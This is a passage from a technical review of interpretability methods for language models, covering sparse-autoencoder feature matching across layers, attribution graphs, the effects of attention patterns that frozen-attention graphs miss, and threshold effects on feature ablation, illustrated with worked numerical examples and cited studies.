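In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general method. They start with a target feature from an autoencoder trained on the residual stream after some layer. They compare its write direction with every write direction in three other autoencoders, which describe the stream before that layer, the output of the layer's attention heads and the output of its MLP. If only the earlier stream contains a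 close match, the layer probably passed the feature along unchanged. If only the attention or MLP output contains one, the layer probably created the feature. Close matches in both the earlier stream and one of these outputs suggest that the layer modified an existing feature. If there are no close matches, the method offers no explanation. Repeating the search layer by layer gives a chain of predecessors.

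The method takes little compute because it needs no text and only one matrix multiplication for each pair of dictionaries. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) instead linked features in GPT-2 Small by how often and how strongly they were active together, which meant collecting statistics for about 6 billion pairs of features over 10 million tokens. Even with that much text, 86% of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 had been active together ten times or fewer. They also tried cosine similarity, but dropped it after unpromising early results. They noted that the residual stream's internal organisation may change from layer to layer, and that comparing weights ignores the data passing through the model.

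### What a close match shows

What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a concept that the model keeps using will often keep its direction. Autoencoders trained at two depths will then both find that direction. But a feature of the residual stream describes what is already in the stream and is not a separate component of the model. Two closely matched features may therefore describe the same vector, in which case removing the first will of course stop the second from activating.

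Laptev and colleagues tested their matches in Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's open models, by removing a feature's best match and checking whether the feature became inactive at the end of the layer. Removing the best match was much more effective than removing one chosen at random from the five best, so the ranking contains causal information. They only scored cases in which a matched predecessor was active, so the test can't show how many real predecessors the method missed.

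Similar write directions also tend to have similar effects on later layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a feature in layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B whose write direction changes the model's behaviour when added to the stream. The most similar features in other layers tended to be less similar, and to have less effect, the farther they were from layer 28. Adding the original feature's direction at earlier layers worked about as well as adding it at layer 28. The features are therefore partly interchangeable for steering the model, but these results don't show that the earlier ones cause the later ones.

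*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) linked residual-stream features across the layers of three image models, using gradients calculated on each image. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best version reproduced 82% to 94% of the models' preference for the target class. Removing a circuit's features in one layer lowered the activations of its later features by about 54%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. Because the links came from gradients rather than the similarity of directions, these results provide little evidence about cosine matching.

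A search for similar directions will also tend to miss some predecessors. Balcells and colleagues found a feature for Estonia in layer 2 that was almost never active without two features in layer 1, one for Baltic countries and one for a group of place names. A feature that combines two others need not closely resemble either. Sometimes most of the directions change between one layer and the next. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that 86.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small's layer 0 had no counterpart in layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. From layer 1 to layer 2, only 16.0% had no such counterpart.

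### An atlas of transitions in Pythia and Gemma

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tried to measure how many links the method misses. Their main experiment used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and catalogued what its layer 8 does in terms of triples:

- a *state* feature $s$, active in the residual stream after layer 7
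- an *update* feature $u$, active in the output of layer 8's MLP
- a *target* feature $t$, active in the residual stream after layer 8.

They trained dictionaries of 33,024 features for these three places. The dictionaries were of a type called TopK, which keeps the 100 largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. In 20 million tokens they found almost 200 million candidate triples, which they scored by

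$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[a_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[a_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[a_t]}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid s,u]$ is the target's average activation when the state and update are both active, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the target's activation. The score is meant to pick out targets that depend on the combination of state and update. Filtering out rare and weak candidates left 262,735 triples.

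To test a triple, Droste and colleagues found tokens on which its state and update were both active. They subtracted the update's contribution, $a_u d_u$, from the MLP output, rebuilt the residual stream and ran it through the target's dictionary again. They counted the effect as strong if the target's activation changed by at least $2\sigma_t$ on average, in either direction. They repeated the procedure on a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, using existing dictionaries. To save time, they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of its 231,198 filtered triples.

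| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effect | 38,125 (14.5%) | 12,139 (40.5%) |
| Of these, both cosines below 0.7 | 33,550 (88.0%) | 6,506 (53.6%) |
| Of these, both cosines below 0.4 | 23,677 (62.1%) | 2,291 (18.9%) |

The two cosines compare the target's write direction with those of the state and the update.

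High similarity still predicted a strong effect. In Pythia, 3,211 triples had an update–target cosine of at least 0.7, and 70.2% of them showed a strong effect, compared with about 14% of the other triples. But these triples account for only 6% of the strong effects. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raises that share to 10%, and 66.2% of the selected triples still show a strong effect. Ruling out every triple below even this lower cut-off would therefore miss about 90% of the strong effects.

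The 88.0% figure makes cosine matching look slightly better than it is. The experimenters removed only the update, so the relevant similarity is between update and target. About half of the 4,575 strong triples that a cut-off of 0.7 would catch have a high cosine only between state and target, which isn't a prediction about the effect of removing the update.

In other ways the figure makes the matching look worse than it is. A cosine of 0.4 is far above chance, since two random directions in Pythia's 768-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and most of the strong triples show moderate similarity between update and target. Laptev and colleagues also take the best match for each target whatever its score, so a fixed cut-off doesn't quite test their method. And since the same update and target can appear in many triples with different states, a single link may be counted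 many times.

"Strong" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. The formula for $\sigma_t$ seems to include the tokens on which the target is inactive, which are nearly all of them. With 100 of 33,024 features active on each token, the average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens. If it always had the same activation when active, $\sigma_t$ would be about 5.5% of that value, and a change of 11% of it would count as strong.

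The evidence against cosine matching is considerably weaker for Gemma. When Droste and colleagues ranked triples by update–target cosine instead, the top 30,000 included 68.2% of the strong effects they had found. Ranking by state–target cosine recovered only 13.8%. If those lists came from the same 231,198 triples, 30,000 chosen at random would have recovered about 13%, so ranking by state–target cosine was barely better than chance. The two experiments used different models, layers and dictionaries, and only the Pythia one covers a full atlas, so there is no basis yet for a general estimate of how many links cosine matching misses.

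### What removing the update measures

In the Pythia ablation, Droste and colleagues subtract the update and immediately re-encode the stream, before any attention head or MLP processes the changed stream. The target's pre-activation therefore drops by exactly the attribution edge from update to target, $a_u\,(d_u \cdot e_t)$, so the result doesn't support the conclusion that aligned directions are a poor guide to causal influence.

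This equality can fail in dictionaries that rescale each input vector before reading it, because the subtraction also changes the scale. It can also fail in a TopK dictionary, where removing the update can push the target out of the 100 largest activations or let it in. The thresholds in Gemma's dictionaries can switch a target off in a similar way. Apart from these effects, the update can change the target only if the update's write direction has a nonzero inner product with the target's *read* direction. The atlas is therefore evidence against write–write cosine similarity, but it can't be direct evidence against virtual weights, because the experiment nearly calculates them.

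The two measures can disagree because a read direction has to separate its feature from similar ones. Suppose two target features have write directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. To respond to the first and ignore the second, feature 1 can use the read direction $e_1 = (1, -4/3)$, since $e_1 \cdot d_1 = 1$ and $e_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.8 - 0.8 = 0$. Now consider two possible updates:

| Update's write direction | Cosine with $d_1$ | Effect on feature 1 per unit of activation |
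|---|---|---|
| $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| $(0, -1)$ | 0 | 1.33 |

Cosine matching picks the wrong update, and the virtual weight picks the right one.

This might also explain why cosine matching did better on Gemma. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports that features in the Gemma 2 dictionaries have closely aligned read and write directions. If the same is true for Gemma 3, comparing two write directions is nearly the same as comparing a write direction with a read direction. Ranking the existing triples by $d_u \cdot e_t$ would test this using only the weights.

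### Whether the state and update interact

Droste and colleagues interpret many of the low-cosine triples as interactions, in which the state and update together produce a target that neither resembles. The ablation doesn't establish this, because it covers only tokens where both features are active.

Suppose the state contributes 2 to the target's pre-activation, the update contributes 3 and everything else contributes 1. Removing the update lowers the total from 6 to 3 when the state is present, and from 4 to 1 when it is absent. The update's effect is 3 in both cases, so there is no interaction, but the triple could still pass the test. To detect an interaction, an experimenter would have to measure the target with both features present, with each removed separately, and with both removed, then check whether the update's effect depends on the state.

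Even that test would detect no interaction in the pre-activation if the re-encoding happened immediately, because the pre-activation is a sum of contributions from the state and the update. Any interaction has to arise either when the target dictionary selects its active features or earlier, inside the MLP, where the state may help determine whether the update is active.

In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed the state feature in the 4,096 highest-ranked state–update pairs, and in 91.9% of them the update changed by at least two of its own standard deviations. This is good evidence that the state affects the update, and it supports a chain in which the state drives the update, which in turn drives the target. In such a chain, the target doesn't need the state and update to be present at the same time.

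The score used to rank the triples can't resolve this question either. When two features' contributions are additive, the score is zero if the features occur independently, but it can be nonzero if they tend to occur together, as they would if one caused the other.

### Where directions do predict effects

Directional similarity has been more reliable when researchers compare features with the model's tokens. Cho and colleagues selected features whose write directions were much closer to one token's input embedding than to any other's. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's logit.

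In one check of 2,872 such features from the LlamaScope dictionaries, every feature was active on its predicted token at least once. Removing the feature lowered the token's logit in 88.3% of cases and changed it by more than 0.1, in either direction, in 69.7%. Across several models and dictionaries, removing these features lowered the logit significantly more than removing others with similar activations in 178 of the 208 layers tested.

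The LlamaScope result is also some evidence for write–write similarity. The underlying Llama models have separate vectors for embedding tokens and predicting them, and the input embedding is what a token writes into the residual stream. A feature direction's similarity to that embedding predicted an effect on the output.

The size and timing of the effect are harder to predict. In Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, removing features from late layers changed the token's logit much more than removing them from early layers, while early removals disrupted more of the layers in between. The effect also depends on the dictionary. When Cho and colleagues matched 627 features by token across two families of dictionaries for the same Gemma models, one family's features had larger effects on later layers. They also found that models depended much less on LlamaScope features than on most Gemma features, and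 suspect that this is due to how the dictionaries were trained. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-based models, so the difference could partly come from the models.

Liu and Deng compare a feature's read direction with the input embeddings, to see which tokens might switch the feature on, and its write direction with the unembedding vectors, to see which tokens the feature promotes. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the early layers have read directions that pick out a coherent group of tokens, but almost none have write directions that do. By the final layer, over half of the write directions pick out a coherent group, and the read directions are no longer very informative. Matching features by their write directions alone ignores which tokens might switch them on.

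Liu and Deng also tested the predictions from write directions. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took 100 features per layer that each promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "chilled". They removed each feature on the text that activated it most and measured the effect on the logit of the token it was most closely aligned with. For comparison, they removed another feature of similar norm that was active at the same position but promoted no such group. The feature that promoted a coherent group had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features.

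These conditions were favourable, since each feature was at its most active and the experimenters looked at the token it was most likely to affect. Only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models had passed the test for a coherent group. Liu and Deng acknowledge that ablation can't confirm what they infer from read directions, because removing a feature's output doesn't show what activated the feature.

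Some features without a clear connection to any token still have a predictable effect. Liu and Deng multiplied write directions by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads to pick out features that should strongly influence where a head attends. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing one of these features changed the attention pattern more than removing its matched feature did. A feature's write direction can therefore matter even when no later feature reads it directly.

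## Attention: when the pattern carries the effect

A feature can affect the output by changing which positions an attention head attends to, even if no later feature takes any of its output as input. Attribution edges omit this effect by design because they treat each head's attention pattern as constant.

### The term that freezing drops

Let $x_k$ be the residual stream at position $k$. At position $q$, a head adds the vector $o_q$ to the stream, where

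$$o_q = \sum_k \alpha_{qk}\,W_{OV}\,x_k, \qquad \alpha_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}, \qquad s_{qk} = x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k.$$

Here $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ are the matrices of the head's OV and QK circuits, and $q$ and $k$ are the query and key positions. The softmax in the middle formula turns the scores $s_{qk}$ into attention weights that add up to 1. Most models also divide the scores by a constant, which $W_{QK}$ can absorb.

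The vector $x_k$ appears both in the score and in what the head copies, so ablating a feature at position $k$ can change both. Suppose a target feature reads the head's output, and let $v_k$ be the inner product of its read direction with $W_{OV}\,x_k$. If primes mark the values after the ablation, the target's pre-activation falls by

$$\sum_k \alpha_k v_k - \sum_k \alpha'_k v'_k = \sum_k \alpha_k\,(v_k - v'_k) + \sum_k (\alpha_k - \alpha'_k)\,v'_k.$$

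The sum with $v_k - v'_k$ is the change in what the head copies. For a path through this one head, it equals the attribution edge. The sum with $\alpha_k - \alpha'_k$ is the change in where the head attends, and freezing the pattern sets this second sum to zero.

Ablating a single feature can substantially change a head's attention pattern. Suppose a head scores two positions 2 and 0, giving them attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If one feature at the first position produces the whole score of 2, ablating it makes the scores equal and both weights become 0.5.

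Suppose this feature also supplies the attended position's value of 1, while the other position has a value of 1 from another source. The head's output is then 1, and the edge from the feature is 0.88. Ablating the feature removes its value but also shifts attention to the other position, whose value is still 1, so the output falls only to 0.50.

Now suppose that the feature contributes only to the attention score. A different feature provides the value of 1 at the attended position, and the other position has a value of 0. The first feature's edge to the target is 0, because the target reads nothing that the head copies from that feature. Yet ablating the feature lowers the output from 0.88 to 0.50.

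| | Feature supplies value and score | Feature supplies only the score |
|---|---|---|
| Output before ablation | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Output after ablation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change in what the head copies (the edge) | 0.88 | 0 |
| Change in where the head attends | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Total effect of ablation | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The score also depends on the query position. If a feature there supplies the query's half of the product, removing it brings the score to 0, just as removing the key feature does. Removing either feature lowers the target by 0.38, and so does removing both. Because the effects aren't additive, no pair of separate edges could represent them correctly.

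### What the graphs miss in practice

Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose case studies in which the attention pattern wasn't the interesting part of the computation. They also found many prompts where freezing the attention pattern made their graphs "essentially useless".

One of these prompts is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Language models are known to do this with induction heads, which attend to a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Here, the head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. But the attribution graph only has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features that promote "Sally" as the next word, and to the logit. It shows what the model copied, but not why it copied from "Sally" rather than from "visiting". The earlier "Aunt" matters because it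 makes "Sally" a match, which affects the head's attention score rather than the value it copies.

The graph for a multiple-choice question has a more serious omission. The prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and to the letter B itself, but it omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues manually found three features that seem to fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

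An omission can also affect only one part of an otherwise informative graph. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly through attention patterns.

Researchers still commonly freeze attention. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats attention computations as constants when it builds attribution graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1, does the same and leaves the QK circuit to future work as a separate and harder problem.

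### A newline feature that looks like a position detector

Attention can also cause errors when its pattern stays fixed, if a researcher reads only the direct virtual weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a transcoder feature that is strongly active only on newline tokens. Its 50 strongest activations all occur in repetitive blocks of declarations in programming code. But its direct weights make it look like a position detector, because the largest positive ones come from token positions and the weight from the newline token is hard to pick out among many weak positive ones. The most negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, on which the feature is sometimes weakly active.

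Position information also reaches the feature through the attention heads, which copy the position embeddings of the tokens they attend to. Turner and colleagues compared the direct and attention contributions across 271 contexts and found that they nearly cancel. For each extra unit from the direct path, the feature received about 0.993 fewer units through attention, and this relationship explained 91.2% of the variance. The sum of the two contributions is roughly constant, and even at its largest it is only about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

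The feature depends on attention to tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of input through this attention, but negative direct weights raise the amount that the other whitespace tokens need before the feature fires. The informative direct weights were therefore the inhibitory ones, which only make sense alongside the attention path.

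Freezing the attention pattern doesn't cause this error. An attribution graph includes the contributions that attention heads carry between tokens, so it could show the cancellation, although those contributions would be spread over edges from many tokens. The graph still wouldn't explain why newline tokens in code attend to "public".

### Letting the gradient through the softmax

One possible remedy is to let the backward pass run through the softmax instead of freezing the pattern. The result is still a linear approximation, and ablation is often too large a change for it to be accurate. In the example where the feature supplies only the score, the slope of the output with respect to the score is $0.88 \times 0.12 = 0.105$. The approximation therefore predicts that removing a score of 2 will lower the output by about 0.21, but the true drop is 0.38. With a score of 6, the head gives the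 position 99.8% of its attention and the slope is almost zero, so the approximation predicts a drop of 0.015, while the true drop is 0.50.

When the feature supplies both the value and the score, the gradient doesn't improve the estimate. Both positions start with a value of 1, so shifting a little attention between them makes no difference, and the estimate stays at 0.88. The error comes from removing the value and moving the attention at the same time.

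Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts with the model's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the output among that unit's inputs. A version for transformers called AttnLRP gives half of a head's share to its attention weights and half to the values it copies, then passes the attention half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. An older version, CP-LRP, gives the whole share to the values, which amounts to treating the attention pattern as fixed.

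*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proved that AttnLRP's rule for products can give different answers for the same function. Its example is $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If a network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three inputs. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the rule assigns 12, 6 and 6. The leave-one-out effect, the drop in output when one input is set to zero, is 24 for every input in both networks. Those effects add up to 72, so no method that divides the output of 24 among the inputs can reproduce them.

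The proof shows only that the scores depend on the order of multiplication. How closely they match leave-one-out effects in a trained model has to be measured. You et al. trained two small networks that classify handwritten digits using attention without a softmax. The networks computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.07 and −0.07 with the leave-one-out effects.

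The next comparison used BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. On short reviews, CP-LRP's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the effects of masking each token, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the improvement came from freezing attention in the middle and later layers.

Freezing the pattern can therefore be better than approximating its changes poorly. Those changes may still matter, since even a correlation of 0.52 leaves most of the variation in the effects unexplained. In a second kind of test, the experimenters removed tokens in order of their scores. AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews, and CP-LRP did slightly better on the long ones. These experiments removed whole tokens rather than features, so they don't directly measure how well attribution edges work.

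### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

The softmax is hard to approximate, but the scores that enter it have a simple exact form. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this to explain attention patterns. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and write each position's stream as a sum of active features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_k$ then gives one term for each combination of a query-side part and a key-side part. For a feature $i$ at the query position and a feature $j$ at the key position, the term is

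$$a_i\,a_j\,\big(d_i^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,d_j\big).$$

Each term in the attention score is another inner product, but between two write directions with the QK matrix in between, and the terms add up to the score. In models that normalise the residual stream first, researchers have to hold the normalisation fixed to split the score this way. Common methods for encoding positions also make the score depend on how far apart the tokens are.

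The number of terms grows with the product of the numbers of active features at the two positions. With 100 active features at each position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs per pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, including each position paired with itself, so a single head has about 2.1 million terms.

Before they can use these terms, the researchers need to know which heads carry an edge. Between two transcoder features in distant layers, the possible routes through heads multiply quickly. With three attention layers of 12 heads in between, there are $13^3 = 2{,}197$ routes, counting the option of skipping each layer, and that ignores the different positions a route can pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features after every layer, so that an edge spans only one layer. A head's contribution to an edge from $s$ to $t$ is then

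$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(d_t^{\top}\,W_{OV}\,d_s\big)\,\alpha_{ts},$$

where $\alpha_{ts}$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's.

This choice has two drawbacks. With autoencoders, edges that pass through an MLP aren't linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The formula also uses the target's write direction, because Kamath and colleagues regard an autoencoder's read directions as only a tool for detecting features. As a result, a head's contribution may not match its effect on the target's activation.

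A term can also add a lot to a score without having much effect on attention. Adding 5 to both scores in the two-position example leaves the weights at 0.88 and 0.12, because only the difference between the scores matters. One term can also make up for most of the loss of another. If two feature pairs each add 2 to one position's score, and the other position's score is 0, the first position's weight is 0.98. Removing one pair lowers that weight by only 0.10, while removing both lowers it by 0.48. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this competition between positions, and that finding important inhibitory effects still takes manual inspection.

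### Testing the explanations

For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms suggest that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only from the input to selected heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The features were still available for copying, so the effect must have come through the attention pattern.

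The method also explained how information about "Aunt" reached "Sally". Earlier heads match features for first names on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. They then copy to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt".

In the multiple-choice question, the heads that lead the model to answer B respond to "correct answer" features on that option's tokens. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features there and added them to the tokens of A or C, the model's answer changed. They could only partly explain how the model marks 1945 as correct. The graph points to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error terms hide the rest.

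A question about bananas shows more clearly how a graph with frozen attention can miss the decisive step. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers trace back to features on "banana" that are fairly generic and don't obviously favour either answer. The difference is in which heads carry the information. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and its output activates a feature for plausible properties. Another set does so when they clash, and its output activates a feature for discordant statements.

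Kamath and colleagues then weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the matching heads to the clashing ones, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of that step. The same heads seem to check simple sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

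These interventions are good evidence that the chosen features affect attention on these prompts. Because they are case studies, they don't show how often a highly ranked pair of features doesn't matter. Kamath and colleagues had to change the inputs to roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to stop the repetition of "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns in all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise start attending to "Sally" and make up for the ones that stopped.

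### Attention features spread over many heads

Having to change so many heads at once is one sign that single heads may be the wrong units. A model could spread one attention behaviour over several heads that also contribute to other behaviours. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features sharing neurons. If it is common, the QK circuit of one head shows only part of why information moves.

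In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for features spread across several heads by training multi-token transcoders, which imitate an attention layer using sparse features. Each feature reads from one position and writes to others using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. They trained 100,000 of these features on a layer of an 18-layer model, then trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

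Jermyn and colleagues consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition. A more restricted dictionary should do somewhat worse anyway, so the lower interpretability is probably the more useful part of the result.

They also found signs that attention features extend across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They consider this significant evidence, but it has a simpler possible explanation. Much of what layer 4 reads from the residual stream is still there at layer 10, so a joint dictionary could save features by describing the same information once. (They ask readers to treat all these results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.)

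Multi-token transcoders reuse the original model's attention patterns, so they can't be used to explain how those patterns form. To study this without the huge number of combinations in the full expansion, Jermyn and colleagues trained features in matched pairs, where each query feature interacts with only one key feature. However, they struggled to reproduce the original patterns with a reasonable number of active features. In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. These were at least easy to interpret, such as ones for repeating surnames and for repeating syllables in words that start with C or K.

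### Attention replacement layers

A replacement attention layer is meant to help researchers explain both what information moves and why. It has many more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active at once, so ideally each head has one clear function. Jermyn and colleagues' first attempt produced some interpretable heads, but they couldn't resolve the difficulties in training the layer.

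*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) made more progress with Lorsa, a method that replaces an attention layer with thousands of sparsely active heads, each of which writes along a single direction. Some of these heads are cleaner and more specific versions of known types, such as induction heads and heads that attend mainly to the first token.

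OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team that developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what the team calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs built this way for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The graphs show Lorsa heads as nodes alongside the transcoder features. For each head, users can see which features, and which pairs of query and key features, contributed most to its attention.

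This adds to the graph the reason a head attends where it does, which the "Aunt Sally" graph lacked. But the largest contributors are still only terms in a score, and the same kind of intervention is needed to show that they affected the pattern. Since a replacement head only imitates the original layer, it could also attend for different reasons.

### Making attention sparse after training

Changing the model so that fewer heads and positions matter would also reduce the problem. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds an open-or-closed gate to every connection between two tokens in every head. Further training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss close to the original.

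In the smallest GPT-2 model, only 0.22% of attention connections remained active on average, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% remained active, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. On a task that involves copying a string of letters, 9 heads were enough to account for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model.

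Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. To account for 90% of an average edge, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions within heads, and 3.4 times fewer heads. Finding which components carry a graph's edges took minutes rather than hours. They didn't do this for OLMo because training the transcoders would have taken too much compute.

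With so few connections left, it becomes practical to trace what determines each one. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the logit for "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Draye and colleagues traced the inputs to the queries and keys of these five heads. Features for "opposite" and "large" mostly affected the keys, while features for quoted or bracketed words mostly affected the queries.

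It is less clear whether this also explains the original model, because the extra training preserved the loss but may have reorganised the model's computation. Draye and colleagues say their result agrees with Kamath and colleagues' study of a similar prompt in French. But in that study, suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made Claude 3.5 Haiku predict synonyms of "small" instead of "large", whereas in the sparse GPT-2 the "opposite" features act mainly on the keys. The two models may solve the problem differently, so a fairer test would trace the queries and keys of the same heads in GPT-2 before and after the extra training.

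## Thresholds, gates and suppressed features

Even when the attention pattern stays fixed, an attribution edge describes only the target's pre-activation. The target then applies its threshold, so a change in pre-activation can leave the activation unchanged or change it by a much larger amount.

Suppose a JumpReLU target has a threshold of 1. If the rest of the stream contributes 0.2 and a source adds 0.6, the pre-activation is 0.8 and the target is off. Ablating the source leaves the target off, so an edge of 0.6 corresponds to no effect. If the rest of the stream contributes 0.9 and the source adds 0.2, the pre-activation is 1.1 and the target is on. Ablating the source lowers the pre-activation to 0.9 and switches the target off, so the target's activation falls by 1.1 even though the edge is only 0.2.

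| Rest of the stream | Edge from source | Activation with source | Activation without source | Fall caused by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |

The edge matches the ablation only in the third row, where the target stays on throughout. Attribution graphs contain only active features, so they normally leave out the cases in the first and last rows, but they do include the second, where the target is active.

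An edge of 0.2 is still a sensible measure of a source's share of the target's input. If two sources each add 0.2 and the rest of the stream adds 0.7, removing either source lowers the target's activation from 1.1 to 0, and so does removing both. The two separate effects add up to 2.2, twice the target's activation.

When ablating a source switches a target off, the target's activation falls by the value of the edge plus whatever pre-activation remains, which is at most the threshold. A higher threshold therefore lets the edge understate the effect of ablation by more. A ReLU target has a threshold of zero, so an edge from an excitatory source can overstate the effect but never understate it.

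### How often features cross the threshold

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often zeroing one feature changes which features are active in the next layer, using pairs of autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. In the five pairs that were TopK dictionaries with 16 or 32 active features per token, this happened in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations.

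A standard attribution graph predicts how each pre-activation will change but keeps the original set of active features. For the main pair, its median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li then applied the same linear predictions to every feature, active or not, and reselected the largest pre-activations. The error fell to 0.121, so most of the original error came from keeping the old set of active features.

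Li found a much smaller problem in a pair of ReLU dictionaries, where the error was 0.075 without reselection and 0.022 with it. Zeroing a feature still pushed some other feature across zero in 69% of cases, but ReLU features switch on gradually, and those crossings made up only 5% of the change. The dictionaries in *Circuit Tracing* use JumpReLU, which Li didn't measure. The size of the problem there should depend on how high the thresholds are and how many features are close to them.

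It is also unclear how much these jumps affect the model's output. Li wrote each method's predicted activations back into the model and checked how well they predicted its preference for the right verb form in a subject–verb agreement task. Reselection made the predictions worse, with an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

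This happens because the dictionary's reconstruction jumps when one feature replaces another, even if the model's state has barely moved. The reconstruction error, which is the part of the state the dictionary misses, then changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess. Li's patch kept the old error, so it included the jump without the correction. Li's result covers only one task and one pair of layers, but it suggests some caution about the example in which the target loses 1.1. The stream moved by only 0.2 along the target's read direction in that example, and the original MLP may respond to that small change without any jump.

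### Gated MLPs

Neurons in most recent language models also have a gate. A neuron in an older model such as GPT-2 takes the inner product of the residual stream with one direction and applies a nonlinear function to it. A gated neuron takes inner products with two directions, a gate direction and a value direction. It applies the nonlinear function to the gate product, then multiplies the result by the value product.

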